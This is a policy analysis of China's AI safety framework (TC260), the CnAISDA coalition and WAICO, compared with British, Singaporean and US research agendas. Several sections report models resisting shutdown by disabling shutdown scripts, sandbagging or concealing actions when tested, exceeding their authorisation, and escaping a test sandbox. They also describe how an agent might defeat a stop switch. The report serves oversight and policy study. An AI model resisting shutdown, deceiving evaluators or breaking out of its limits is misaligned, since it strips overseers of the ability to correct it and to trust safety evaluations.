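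Version 3.0 also calls for research into "consensus norms" (共识性准则) on catastrophic AI risks. Developing these norms is a task for diplomats and lawyers as much as for engineers, and the opening principles do not define "catastrophic". The entry on models whose behaviour departs from expectations is more useful to engineers because it lists behaviours that a tester can observe: deceiving evaluators, hiding real abilities and refusing users' instructions. None of these behaviours requires self-awareness, which TC260 included in 2024 and 2025 and which nobody knows how to test for.

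### Xi Jinping's statement

Much of the principle on loss of control in version 3.0 follows a speech by Xi Jinping. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi called for constantly refined measures to "forestall loss of control", as well as laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the speech. MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate. Xi also said AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times.

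Two months later, TC260 used the same four elements in the same order and ended the principle with the same demand for human control. Xi had already named all four to the Politburo in April 2025. TC260 and Xi seem to have borrowed from each other, since Xi also told the conference to pay close attention to "intrinsic and derivative risks", two of the Framework's categories.

The principle therefore reflects a political instruction more than a new technical finding. This gives it weight with officials, but Xi's words do not specify which kind of loss of control they should prepare for. Premier Li Qiang was no more specific in June, when he told the Summer Davos meeting in Dalian that humanity could lose control if governments were slow to regulate. OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026) lists disruption to jobs, security threats and ethical lapses among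 the dangers he raised in the same speech.

### Malfunction, weapons knowledge and escape

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, uses a narrower definition, under which AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts this definition in a proposal for handling loss-of-control incidents. Few of the Chinese passages describe situations that meet both conditions.

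| Sense | Passage | Outside anyone's control? | Very hard to regain control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 1.0: systems in energy or transport degrade, stop or go out of control after improper use or an attack | Perhaps briefly | Usually not |
| Malfunction | May 2026 guidelines on agents: "operational loss of control" | Perhaps briefly | Usually not |
| Malfunction | 3.0: one robot in a group goes out of control | Perhaps briefly | Usually not |
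| Weapons knowledge | 2.0: loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | No, a person is using the AI | Yes, for the knowledge |
| Weapons knowledge | 2.0: terrorists use such knowledge and undermine existing control regimes | No | Yes, for the knowledge |
| Escape | 1.0: AI tries to seize control from humans | Yes, if it succeeds | Yes, if it succeeds |
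| Escape | 2.0: the same after a sudden leap in intelligence | Yes, if it succeeds | Yes, if it succeeds |
| Escape | 3.0: models refuse to shut down or hide what they have done | In part | Not in the reported cases |

A malfunction can kill people without meeting the international definition, as when a warehouse robot starts ramming shelves but a worker can still cut the power. In version 1.0, TC260 listed this kind of loss of control alongside interrupted service and falling performance, which are ordinary engineering problems. The joint guidelines on agents likewise list "operational loss of control" with data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. Malfunctions have become more serious as agents have gained the ability to act. In a state television interview reposted by the news site 杭州网 (Hangzhou Net), Wen Yuheng calls this a structural change, because an agent's online actions can now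 cause physical harm.

Loss of control over weapons knowledge can happen even when the AI does exactly what its user wants, as when a chatbot gives a terrorist a recipe for a nerve agent. The authorities lose control over who has the knowledge, and they can't regain it once the recipe has spread. Making models perfectly obedient would not solve this problem. In 2024, TC260 treated the same danger as misuse of dual-use technology. Calling it loss of control in 2025 may have made it sound more urgent, but it also blurred the term. In version 3.0, TC260 describes a similar problem with hacking skills more clearly, as the "spread" (扩散) of attack capabilities.

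The takeover passages in versions 1.0 and 2.0 fit the international definition, since an AI with resources and copies on many computers would be very hard to bring back under control. The incidents in version 3.0 are less extreme. Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, and at least one broke into outside systems, but people could still find the models and shut them down.

Hu Naying, a deputy director for safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, uses a separate term for such incidents, "behaviour that crosses bounds" (行为越界). In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), Hu argues that the incidents do not show that AI is generally out of control or conscious. Some of the tests were run without safeguards that the public versions have. But Hu also reports that CAICT reproduced the behaviour, and that under certain test conditions some leading models exceeded their authorisation and attacked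 real systems. Hu notes that a model can do real damage by deceiving people, whether or not it has anything like a human intention to deceive.

Hu's term covers cases between a breakdown and an escape, which the Framework's vocabulary handles poorly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, similarly distinguishes three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A graded scale would help Chinese standards writers too, because a test for a small deviation is much easier to write than a test for a takeover.

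Two passages in version 3.0 are less clear about what loss of control means. The principle on loss of control lists agents whose behaviour gets out of control (智能体行为失控) as a prominent risk. "Prominent" suggests a problem that companies already have, but the principle ends with a requirement that AI always stay under human control, which could also cover a takeover. The preface raises the question of whether the speed and direction of AI's development will exceed what people can foresee and control. This concerns control over the technology as a whole, much as "controllable" in the 2017 Plan referred mostly to the development of AI rather than to any single machine.

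### How Chinese experts read the term

Hong Yanqing, a professor of cybersecurity at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the material on extreme risks one of the most important updates in version 2.0. In a commentary that Sheehan and Singer quote, Hong writes that it brought "existential risks" into policy considerations, giving as examples AI-made weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. Grouping these two risks makes sense if the criterion is how many people could die, though they need quite different countermeasures. According to Jiang, Hong also reads the new principle as a guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival.

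Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, sees a "major leap" in the logic of version 2.0, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang writes in a commentary on the CAC's website that the Framework is meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. An AI that helped people organise protests might threaten social stability, in the party's view, while doing what its users asked. Sheehan and Singer describe the party's fear that AI could escape human control, and therefore the party's control.

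Both commentaries explain an official document to the public, so they are better evidence of what the regulator wanted readers to notice than of independent expert opinion. They do show that "loss of control" in version 2.0 meant more than faulty machines. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that Beijing had raised AI safety as something to think through but had not made up its mind. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. This fits the control measures in the Framework, most of which rely on a person in the right place with the right equipment being able to stop a system. The language alone does not show whether officials and funders act on it.

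### The proposed control measures

In version 1.0, TC260 listed only one technical measure for the risk of an AI takeover, "high-efficient emergency management and control". The measure applied to AI in government departments, critical infrastructure, and areas that affect public safety or health, but not to AI laboratories, where a model with dangerous new abilities would probably appear first. Elsewhere in the document, TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities passed a certain threshold, which would cover powerful models whatever their use, but it did not specify the threshold.

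Version 1.0 also advises users in these key sectors to keep AI under human authorisation and control, record when staff reject its decisions, and be able to return quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. The last point is important because engineers may hesitate to turn off an agent, even when it is clearly misbehaving, if it has run a power grid for five years and they have forgotten how to do it by hand.

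In version 2.0, TC260 added an appendix on the basic principles of trustworthy AI, with human control at the top. Under that principle, people should have a control system at critical stages and make the final decision. The appendix also covers value alignment, according to Jiang. That makes TC260's idea of trustworthiness broader than the five properties in CAICT's 2021 white paper, none of which concerned a system's goals. The appendix remains in version 3.0.

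For "extreme situations", version 2.0 proposes circuit breakers and one-click control. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when a measurement passes a limit. The grid agent's operator might set the breaker to trip after 20 switching operations in a minute. If the limit is too low, the breaker will interrupt normal work, and if it is too high, damage may occur before it trips. Researchers would need to find measurements that reliably change before harm occurs.

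One-click control depends on a person noticing the problem and pressing a button. An agent that takes ten actions a second can take 600 in the minute an engineer needs to read an alert and decide. Monitoring and early warning are supposed to give people more time. Version 3.0 combines them with laws and emergency response in its principle on loss of control.

These measures suit malfunctions best. A circuit breaker can halt a faulty agent, and a person who must approve large payments can catch a mistaken one. The measures do much less to contain weapons knowledge, because a circuit breaker can't recall a recipe or a copy of an open-weight model. TC260 relies on keeping sensitive material out of training data to address that danger.

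### Whether a stop switch works on a system that resists

A stop switch works only if the system lets people use it. A capable agent might resist being turned off because it predicts that it would then fail to reach its goal, even if it has no fear of death or wish for power. It might disable the switch, copy itself to another computer or persuade the operator to wait. It might also hide what it is doing, so that nobody sees a reason to turn it off.

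The objection is especially damaging to version 2.0, in which TC260 imagines an AI that copies itself and competes with people for control, and then proposes one-click control for extreme situations. The measure is weakest in the situation it was proposed for, because one click would stop only the copy that the operator knows about.

In version 3.0, TC260 includes a box on reports of models that were ordered to shut down but kept working by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Other models reportedly detected that they were being evaluated, then lowered their performance or disguised what they had done to get a better result. TC260 concludes that such behaviour poses new challenges to people's ability to control and interrupt AI and to the validity of safety evaluations.

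TC260's version 3.0 recognises that models may resist being shut down, which is a real advance on the previous version. It classes this as an inherent risk, which makes it a matter for developers. But it only partly meets the objection, because its general principle does not explain how to stop a model that resists. Laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response all depend at some point on a person being able to stop the system. In state television's report on the release of version 3.0, officials and experts talked about testing, tracing problems and emergency handling, but none described a way to test whether a model will resist being shut down.

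In a Xinhua article, Hu calls for safeguards that are independent of the model, such as network isolation, minimal permissions, detection of unusual behaviour and independent audits. Hu argues that telling an agent to stay offline or respect its limits does not replace cutting its connection or restricting its account. Hu also wants actions that involve money, important data or production equipment to require a person's confirmation and an outside check, and operators to be able to halt the task and revoke the agent's permissions.

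The model could disable the shutdown script because it had access to it. If the operator can cut power to the server from a separate machine that the model can't access, the model can't prevent a shutdown by editing files. Much of this is ordinary security engineering that Chinese companies could do now.

Independent safeguards are less reliable against models that are good at finding security flaws. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. That environment was meant to be a barrier outside the model's control. Hu accepts that such defences need to be stronger as models get better at finding and exploiting flaws, and also asks for training that teaches models to respect their permissions and stop when they reach those limits during long tasks. Hu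 adds that a model may recognise a risk and carry on anyway, so developers would have to test what it does as well as what it appears to understand.

Concealment is harder still to deal with, because an outside switch is of little use if nobody sees a reason to press it. A model that recognises tests could also pass the independent pre-release checks that Hu recommends. To catch such a model, testers would need the disguised tests that CAICT has described, or methods of reading the model's internal workings well enough to see what it is planning.

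## The China AI Safety and Development Association

Several governments have assigned the testing of advanced models to an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that works on AI risks. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists three core functions of these institutes: technical research and evaluation, standards, and international cooperation. China's self-described counterpart is CnAISDA, a coalition of universities and research bodies that debuted on 11 February 2025 alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. So far it has mostly organised international exchange and left research and standards to its members.

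CnAISDA's Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". It uses "network" instead of "association" and puts development before safety. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, suggest that the founders may have reversed the order in English to stress safety to foreign audiences. Their study for the Carnegie Endowment came out on 16 June 2025, which probably explains why some accounts date CnAISDA itself to that June.

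### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England that China also attended. Chinese experts began publicly discussing a Chinese institute in June 2024, at a conference in Beijing. A month later, the party's Third Plenum called for oversight of AI safety, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute. Some put up websites that already claimed the title.

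That November, an international network of safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its ten founding members included Kenya and Singapore but not China, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings. DigiChina believes China was not a member at least partly because it had no such institute. CnAISDA gave foreign institutes a Chinese body to invite.

At the launch in Paris, CnAISDA presented a six-point initiative on international cooperation. It proposed that the United Nations be the main forum for AI governance, that safety institutes discuss shared risks, and that countries spend more on safety research. The English text also calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, but the Chinese text mentions only early warning, not thresholds. The difference matters to researchers because they would need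 a measurement and a cut-off point to set a threshold, while a warning can be based on an expert's opinion.

Another goal of the initiative is for the world to be able to curb the spread of dangerous models. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who announced CnAISDA in Paris, defended open-source models in a newspaper article the next day. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse but argued that openness helps people find problems. Her defense of openness is hard to reconcile with curbing the spread of the most dangerous models.

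### Why a coalition

Singer and colleagues think the government chose a coalition to avoid picking a winner among the competing institutions. A coalition also let it decide later who, if anyone, should test Chinese models, and put no new burden on developers. That was convenient in early 2025, when DeepSeek's success had made leaders keen to spread AI through the economy. Canada, France and India had already built their institutes from existing organisations.

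Technology analyst Paul Triolo notes that China also governs semiconductors and quantum technology through overlapping institutions. His comment appears in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of reports by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues on that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai.

These explanations are plausible, and the Carnegie study draws on dozens of interviews, but the government doesn't appear to have published its own reasons. Singer and colleagues suspect that officials backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. This simpler motive may be a sufficient explanation, because a few famous scientists under a shared name can take part without a new budget.

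CnAISDA's relationship with the state remains unclear. MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* calls it "semi-governmental". In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, said that several institutions had set it up with government support. According to Concordia AI, this was the first public confirmation by an official. The Carnegie study had already named the commission as a possible sponsor. If the commission is the sponsor, CnAISDA is backed by an agency that usually favours growth in AI policy, which would fit a name that gives development the same weight as safety.

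### The members and leading figures

| Member | What it brings |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | CnAISDA's address and telephone number; experts in policy and diplomacy; work on safety benchmarks |
| Peking University | Academic research, including work on alignment |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Model evaluations; conferences for Chinese and foreign researchers |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Experience of both training and testing large models |
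| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Help with organising the Paris launch |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research on AI ethics and safety; links to the UN through the scientist Zeng Yi |
| CAICT | Product tests, industry commitments and a link to the industry ministry |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Research and support services for government and industry bodies |

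Unlike the other members, CCID had done little on AI. Singer and colleagues guess that it either provides administrative support or represents industrial development among members more concerned with safety. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng directs, is a more obvious candidate because it evaluates models and studies extreme risks, but it isn't on the list of members.

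The three best-known figures all work at Tsinghua. Fu Ying heads its Center for International Security and Strategy and has been CnAISDA's main public voice, although the Carnegie researchers did not find her name on the association's website. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He told the World AI Conference in 2024 that AI could amount to a new species far more powerful than people, and that "we are going to be eliminated" if nobody acts. Xue Lan advises the State Council and chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms.

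All three had influence long before CnAISDA existed, so it's hard to tell what the association adds. Singer and colleagues suggested that Xi Jinping's remarks on AI risk to the Politburo in April 2025, two months after the Paris launch, might reflect the association's influence. But the scientist who briefed the Politburo that day, Zheng Nanning, is a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of the association.

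### Research, standards and exchange

CnAISDA does not appear to have published any model evaluations or technical research under its own name, though its members publish both. At a CnAISDA event in July 2026, Yao presented new safety benchmarks and automated tests of frontier models as the work of a Tsinghua team. CAICT's tests and Shanghai AI Lab's risk evaluations also appear under those institutions' names.

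Triolo argues that foreign observers may have been wrong to look for a single Chinese safety institute, because a network of organisations now does much of the work. In his account, groups in Shanghai build the technical tools for testing, while groups in Beijing define the risks and work on governance. This is a fair objection to judging CnAISDA alone, since a good test is just as useful whichever institution runs it.

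However, a group of testers may lack a single institute's means of resolving conflicting results. If CAICT rates a new model as low risk and Shanghai AI Lab rates it as high risk, CnAISDA has no public procedure for settling the disagreement, and neither member has a known duty to repeat the other's test.

CnAISDA's influence on standards comes through its leaders. Its website lists Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Wei Kai of CAICT among them, and the two are also the chair and a vice-chair of TC260's new working group on AI safety. They could carry ideas from CnAISDA's meetings directly into national standards, but TC260 would issue those standards, and CnAISDA has no formal role in approving them. CnAISDA also hosted the announcement of the expanded industry safety commitments in July 2025, which CAICT and the AI Industry Alliance manage.

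The only function CnAISDA clearly performs itself is international exchange, mostly through meetings. No joint test between CnAISDA and a foreign safety institute appears to be public. Singapore has worked on red-teaming with BAAI, a CnAISDA member, so members can take part in technical cooperation without the association.

Cooperation with Americans is harder. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars organisations under US jurisdiction from trading with BAAI or transferring technology to it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article by the Carnegie study's authors, points out that the list doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but the limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI. An American institute would probably take less legal risk by discussing test methods with BAAI than by sharing the software to run them.

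### Comparison with the UK AI Security Institute

| | UK AI Security Institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | New government organisation | Coalition of existing institutions, with government support |
| Staff | Over 100 full-time | No dedicated staff known |
| Budget | £50 million a year (about $68 million) | No separate budget known |
| Access to models | Works with companies to test their models | None of its own known; members test models separately |

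The British figures and the first findings on CnAISDA come from the Carnegie study of June 2025. AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff or budget, and it does not seem to have announced either since. The comparison understates what the coalition could do, because member institutions can lend people and pay for events, but it does show how little CnAISDA could do if they lost interest.

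The gap in access to models matters most for safety. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so CAICT and others can test those models without permission, but only after release, when it is too late to withdraw a dangerous one. Testing before release requires the developer's consent or a law that compels it.

Shanghai AI Lab is probably the member best equipped for such tests, since it trains large models itself. But Triolo found little public evidence that the lab can demand early access to models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. A company that gave the lab an unreleased model would also be showing its work to a potential competitor. The CAC, which can keep a chatbot from opening to the public, isn't a member of CnAISDA.

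### What CnAISDA has done since its launch

The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University reported in *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) that the Paris event brought together more than 60 experts and that the organisers counted over 140,000 online viewers. Speakers covered farming, health care and extreme risks, and the organisers emphasised closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries.

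CnAISDA's next major public activity was a three-hour plenary session on development and safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Concordia AI calls it the conference's first main session to focus explicitly on AI safety. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who warns of extreme risks from AI. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields.

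At the 2026 conference, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening dialogue on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people took part, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, lists the main subjects as risk assessment, safety standards and ways for countries to recognise each other's standards. A researcher from Shanghai AI Lab presented a model for grading the maturity of safety capabilities. TC260's priorities for 2026 include a similar assessment.

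Yao told the meeting that the three main kinds of risk from frontier AI are misuse, long-horizon loss of control and cognitive erosion. He called for open methods and reproducible evaluations. CnAISDA's stated priorities are research on evaluating frontier models, safety standards and international dialogue. These priorities closely match the three functions of a safety institute, but CnAISDA has set no public targets or dates for them.

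The six-point initiative seems to be the only substantial document that CnAISDA has issued by itself. Its leaders have produced more through other channels, and readers can easily mistake that work for the association's. In April 2026, for example, Yao joined Bengio and other scientists in London for the fifth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that predates CnAISDA. According to Tsinghua University's AIR, in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they warned in a joint statement that within a year, groups with limited technical skills might be able to use some cyberattack methods now limited to states. Fu Ying's centre has also run its own talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2019.

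### Whether the World AI Cooperation Organization has replaced it

In September 2025 Geopolitechs predicted that the new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. At the time, China had announced little more than WAICO's general aims and a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. According to Fudan University, Xi proposed the organisation to Asian and Pacific leaders that November, and its purposes included shared governance rules and technical standards. China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026.

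WAICO has more political weight than CnAISDA. China's foreign minister signed the agreement, the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony, and Xi presented the organisation as a milestone in his speech to the World AI Conference. CnAISDA's dialogue took place behind closed doors the following evening.

But China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, so it cannot simply act as China's national safety institute. Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to the conference reports, sees it mainly as a way to provide developing countries with infrastructure and skills. No major Western democracy was among its founders. A British institute that wanted to compare test methods with Chinese researchers would therefore still need a partner such as CnAISDA or one of its members.

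CnAISDA also kept its claim to the role. Four days after co-hosting CnAISDA's July dialogue, the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University said that CnAISDA would strengthen its ties with foreign safety institutes while "representing China". As a co-host, the institute had reason to promote the association's standing. But British and American delegates attended a CnAISDA meeting two days after the WAICO signing, which suggests that WAICO had not yet taken over.

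The two bodies are more likely to compete over standards. RCC, a regional communications body based in Russia, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions, and CnAISDA wants countries to recognise each other's safety standards. If WAICO's members agreed to accept common safety tests, CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab could supply the tests directly, leaving CnAISDA with little to do. WAICO is not yet close to such an agreement. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that in August 2026 WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance, and that eight more countries had joined.

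A planned AI dialogue between the Chinese and American governments may matter more than WAICO for relations between the two countries. Their presidents agreed to start the dialogue in May 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Officials in such talks could negotiate commitments on behalf of their governments. CnAISDA has no known authority to do so, though its members could provide technical advice.

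## How Chinese priorities compare with Western and international research agendas

China has no single public list of AI safety research priorities, so its priorities have to be gathered from the Framework, the funding calls and the standards. This section compares them with three of the lists that other countries and groups of scientists have published.

### Three yardsticks

The broadest international agenda is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). It came out in July 2026, two months after a conference that Singapore organised, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. It covers technical research on general-purpose AI, but not policy, and divides the work into risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience. Societal resilience means preparing society for the failures and misuse that other measures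 don't prevent. It became a separate heading in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

The British point of comparison is the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*. It dates from 6 May 2025, according to the trade body techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), three months after the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. The institute studies six fields of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and AI's influence on people. Other teams work on safeguards, control and alignment. The agenda is more than a year old but still seems current. In a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, technology minister Narayan (2026) described the same work on models that might evade human control. The institute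 was also recruiting for a post on agents that spring (AI Security Institute, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*).

The nearest US equivalent to TC260's Framework is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the standards agency NIST published in January 2023. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. Both documents are voluntary. The main one describes the qualities of trustworthy AI, including security, explainability, privacy and fairness. The profile lists twelve risks, including help with CBRN weapons, false statements, hateful content and damage to the environment.

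These documents have different purposes. The Singapore Consensus lists what its contributors would like the world to study, the UK's AI Security Institute describes its own staff's work, and NIST and TC260 advise organisations on managing risk. If TC260 leaves out a research problem, it may have thought companies could do nothing about it yet. Secrecy also complicates the comparison, because the AI Security Institute gives no details of its work on dual-use science and Chinese bodies may be holding back similar work.

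### Direction by direction

In the Chinese columns, "funded" refers to the public calls for research proposals, and "standard" includes standards still in preparation.

| Direction | Singapore Consensus | UK institute | NIST | China: named | China: funded | China: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Yes, with doubts | Yes, to catch deception | Yes | Yes, since 2017 | Yes, mostly for science | Planned |
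| Robustness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mainly benchmarks |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Yes | Yes, a main task | Yes | Dangers named more than tests | Red-teaming only | Cyber misuse |
| Oversight of more capable systems | Yes | Yes | No | Only as human control | No | No |
| Detection of deception | Yes | Yes | No separate entry | Yes | Not by name | No |
| Agent security | Yes, in detail | Yes | No separate entry | Yes | Yes | In preparation |
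| Content security | Abuse images, harmful advice | Crime, manipulation | Hateful, violent and obscene content | Yes, including politics | Yes | In force |
| Open-weight safeguards | Yes | Yes | No separate entry | Yes | No | No |
| Social effects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fairness testing | Partly |

A "yes" in the Chinese columns can mean either a single sentence or a programme worth millions of yuan.

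### The same problem in other words

Chinese priorities match those abroad most closely on agent security. Casper and Mindermann's companion report gives ten principles for managing agents. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. TC260 likewise lists excessive permissions as a risk. Another principle, traceable identity, corresponds to the digital IDs in China's joint guidelines of May 2026. A third, interruptibility, corresponds to the guidelines' instruction that developers be able to interrupt an agent. This overlap is expected, because the companion report draws on governance documents from China as well as from the United States, Singapore and the EU.

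Testers in Britain and China have also found that AI agents often carry out malicious tasks without any jailbreak. The British institute found this in leading models using AgentHarm, a benchmark it built, and CAICT found it in its tests of agents in early 2026. Chinese officials have identified the problem, NSFC has offered funding for research on it, and TC260 is writing standards, so China is not behind in this area, at least in its official plans.

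Chinese and international priorities match nearly as closely on robustness. The Singapore Consensus cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial systems, and it calls adversarial training a standard but flawed defence. CAICT's coding tests exposed the same weakness in Chinese open-weight models. NSFC has offered funding for robustness research, and the industry ministry's planned benchmark will measure robustness.

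Chinese and Western institutions want explainability for different purposes. TC260 wants it mainly so that people can trace faults, and NSFC mainly as an aid to science. The AI Security Institute wants to look inside a model for signs that it is lying, for example with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. A method that explains a rejected loan may be useless for detecting lies. The Singapore Consensus is less enthusiastic about interpretability than TC260 was in 2024, and says it's unclear whether the newer techniques do better than simpler tests of a model's behaviour alone. China's larger investment in "explainable" AI is therefore weak evidence of a lead in safety.

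The British and Singapore documents mostly put what TC260 calls derivative risks under societal resilience. All three cover jobs and dependence on AI. The British institute plans to measure such effects through interviews, field observation and data on how businesses use AI, while TC260 mainly lists them. Measurement can give early warning. One study cited in the Singapore document found a sharp rise in talk of emotional dependence on a ChatGPT forum almost six months before journalists reported it. China has moved faster on rules, though. TC260's priorities for 2026 include a standard for services in which AI behaves like a person.

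### The same problem at a lower rank

**Dangerous capabilities.** Chinese documents have named weapons and cyberattacks as dangers since 2024, but they say little about how to measure a model's contribution to either. Casper and Mindermann recommend uplift studies, which measure how much an AI model helps with a task by comparing a group that uses it with a group that doesn't. For cyber misuse, the British institute has built more than 80 automated tests. It also has specialists question models directly, because automated tests can miss what a skilled attacker would get out of a model.

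CAICT's coding tests are the nearest Chinese equivalent and good evidence that a state-backed body can do this work. But no public Chinese call has included uplift studies on weapons, and a company can meet the national standard on generative AI without testing for weapons knowledge. TC260 advises keeping such material out of training data but doesn't include a test of the result, while the Singapore Consensus calls for both filtering and testing.

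Chinese priorities differ most from Western and international agendas on the oversight of more capable AI systems. A person can check a short computer program written by an AI, but may not be able to check a million lines of code or a new scientific theory. Research on "scalable oversight" looks for ways a weaker judge could reward the right behaviour. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides who won.

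The AI Security Institute hopes to fix a known flaw in debate, which is that a dishonest system can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest one would need exponentially longer to find the mistake. The institute's theorists also look for "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a system will have some property, such as honesty, if its training has fully converged. They then need separate evidence that real training fully converges.

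The Chinese documents rely instead on a person making the final decision. They discuss at length whether that person has the authority to stop a system, but say very little about whether the person can understand what it is doing. Chinese developers already face the same difficulty, however, because one training method that CAICT recommends uses a reward model to score answers, which means one AI is judging another. The Singapore contributors call the unverified alignment of such AI overseers a core research gap.

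Funding follows the same pattern. The Alignment Project, an international fund supported by the British institute, awarded over £27 million (roughly 250 million yuan) to more than 60 projects in its first round. That is nearly 30 times what the three safety topics in NSFC's 2024 call would receive if its funding were split evenly. The difference comes mainly from the number of projects, since the average award is about 4 million yuan, compared with NSFC's 2 to 3 million. The Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* lists designing systems that don't attempt dangerous actions in the first place as one of the fund's two goals.

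TC260 now lists models that deceive evaluators or hide their abilities, and CAICT has described ways to detect them. Neither body has produced a standard on deception, and no funding call names it. The closest is NSFC's 2024 topic on "abnormal behaviour".

The British agenda is more specific than the Chinese documents about sandbagging, which means deliberately performing worse in a test. It separates three forms: a model might notice that it is in a test, behave well until the date suggests that testing is over, or misbehave so rarely that testers miss it. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, for example, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it. Each form needs its own countermeasure. Chinese scientists have covered some of this detail in their research, including the Fudan University work on "evaluation faking" that the Singapore contributors cite.

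Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, which gives China a strong reason to prioritize research on safeguards for them. TC260 listed removable safeguards as a risk in version 3.0 of its framework, but the work on marking models that NSFC's 2024 call funded was largely about proving who owns them.

The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers try retraining a model for harm before releasing it, to see what criminals could do with it. It also reports that the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge withstand only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining, and that filtered training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove. TC260 has asked for this filtering since 2024, but only in one sentence. Chinese guidance included the right measure early but has added little detail since. Commercial interest in open models may be one reason,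 though no document states this.

### Problems that only one side counts as safety

Chinese and international agendas partly overlap on content security. The Chinese rules and the Singapore list both cover sexual images and advice that harms vulnerable users. For child abuse images and similar material, Casper and Mindermann say the science is comparatively mature and the main obstacle is getting everyone to adopt common standards for detection, watermarks and labels. China is ahead of most countries on adoption because its labelling rules are binding.

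The political part of content security has no counterpart in the three yardsticks, none of which treats criticism of a government as a safety failure. The British institute does study whether AI can subtly influence people for political ends, which also worries China's security officials. In a September 2026 essay described in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, put political security first among six categories of AI risk, citing hostile forces' use of fake video and automated accounts to divide society. The British institute wants to protect people's freedom to make up their own minds, while Chen's response includes stronger party leadership.

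The US government also has an interest in the political content of AI models' answers. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked CAISI, the testing centre within NIST, to check Chinese models for censorship and party talking points. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. This is a much smaller intervention than a licensing test on political answers, but it shows that a change of government can also change which risks an American framework lists.

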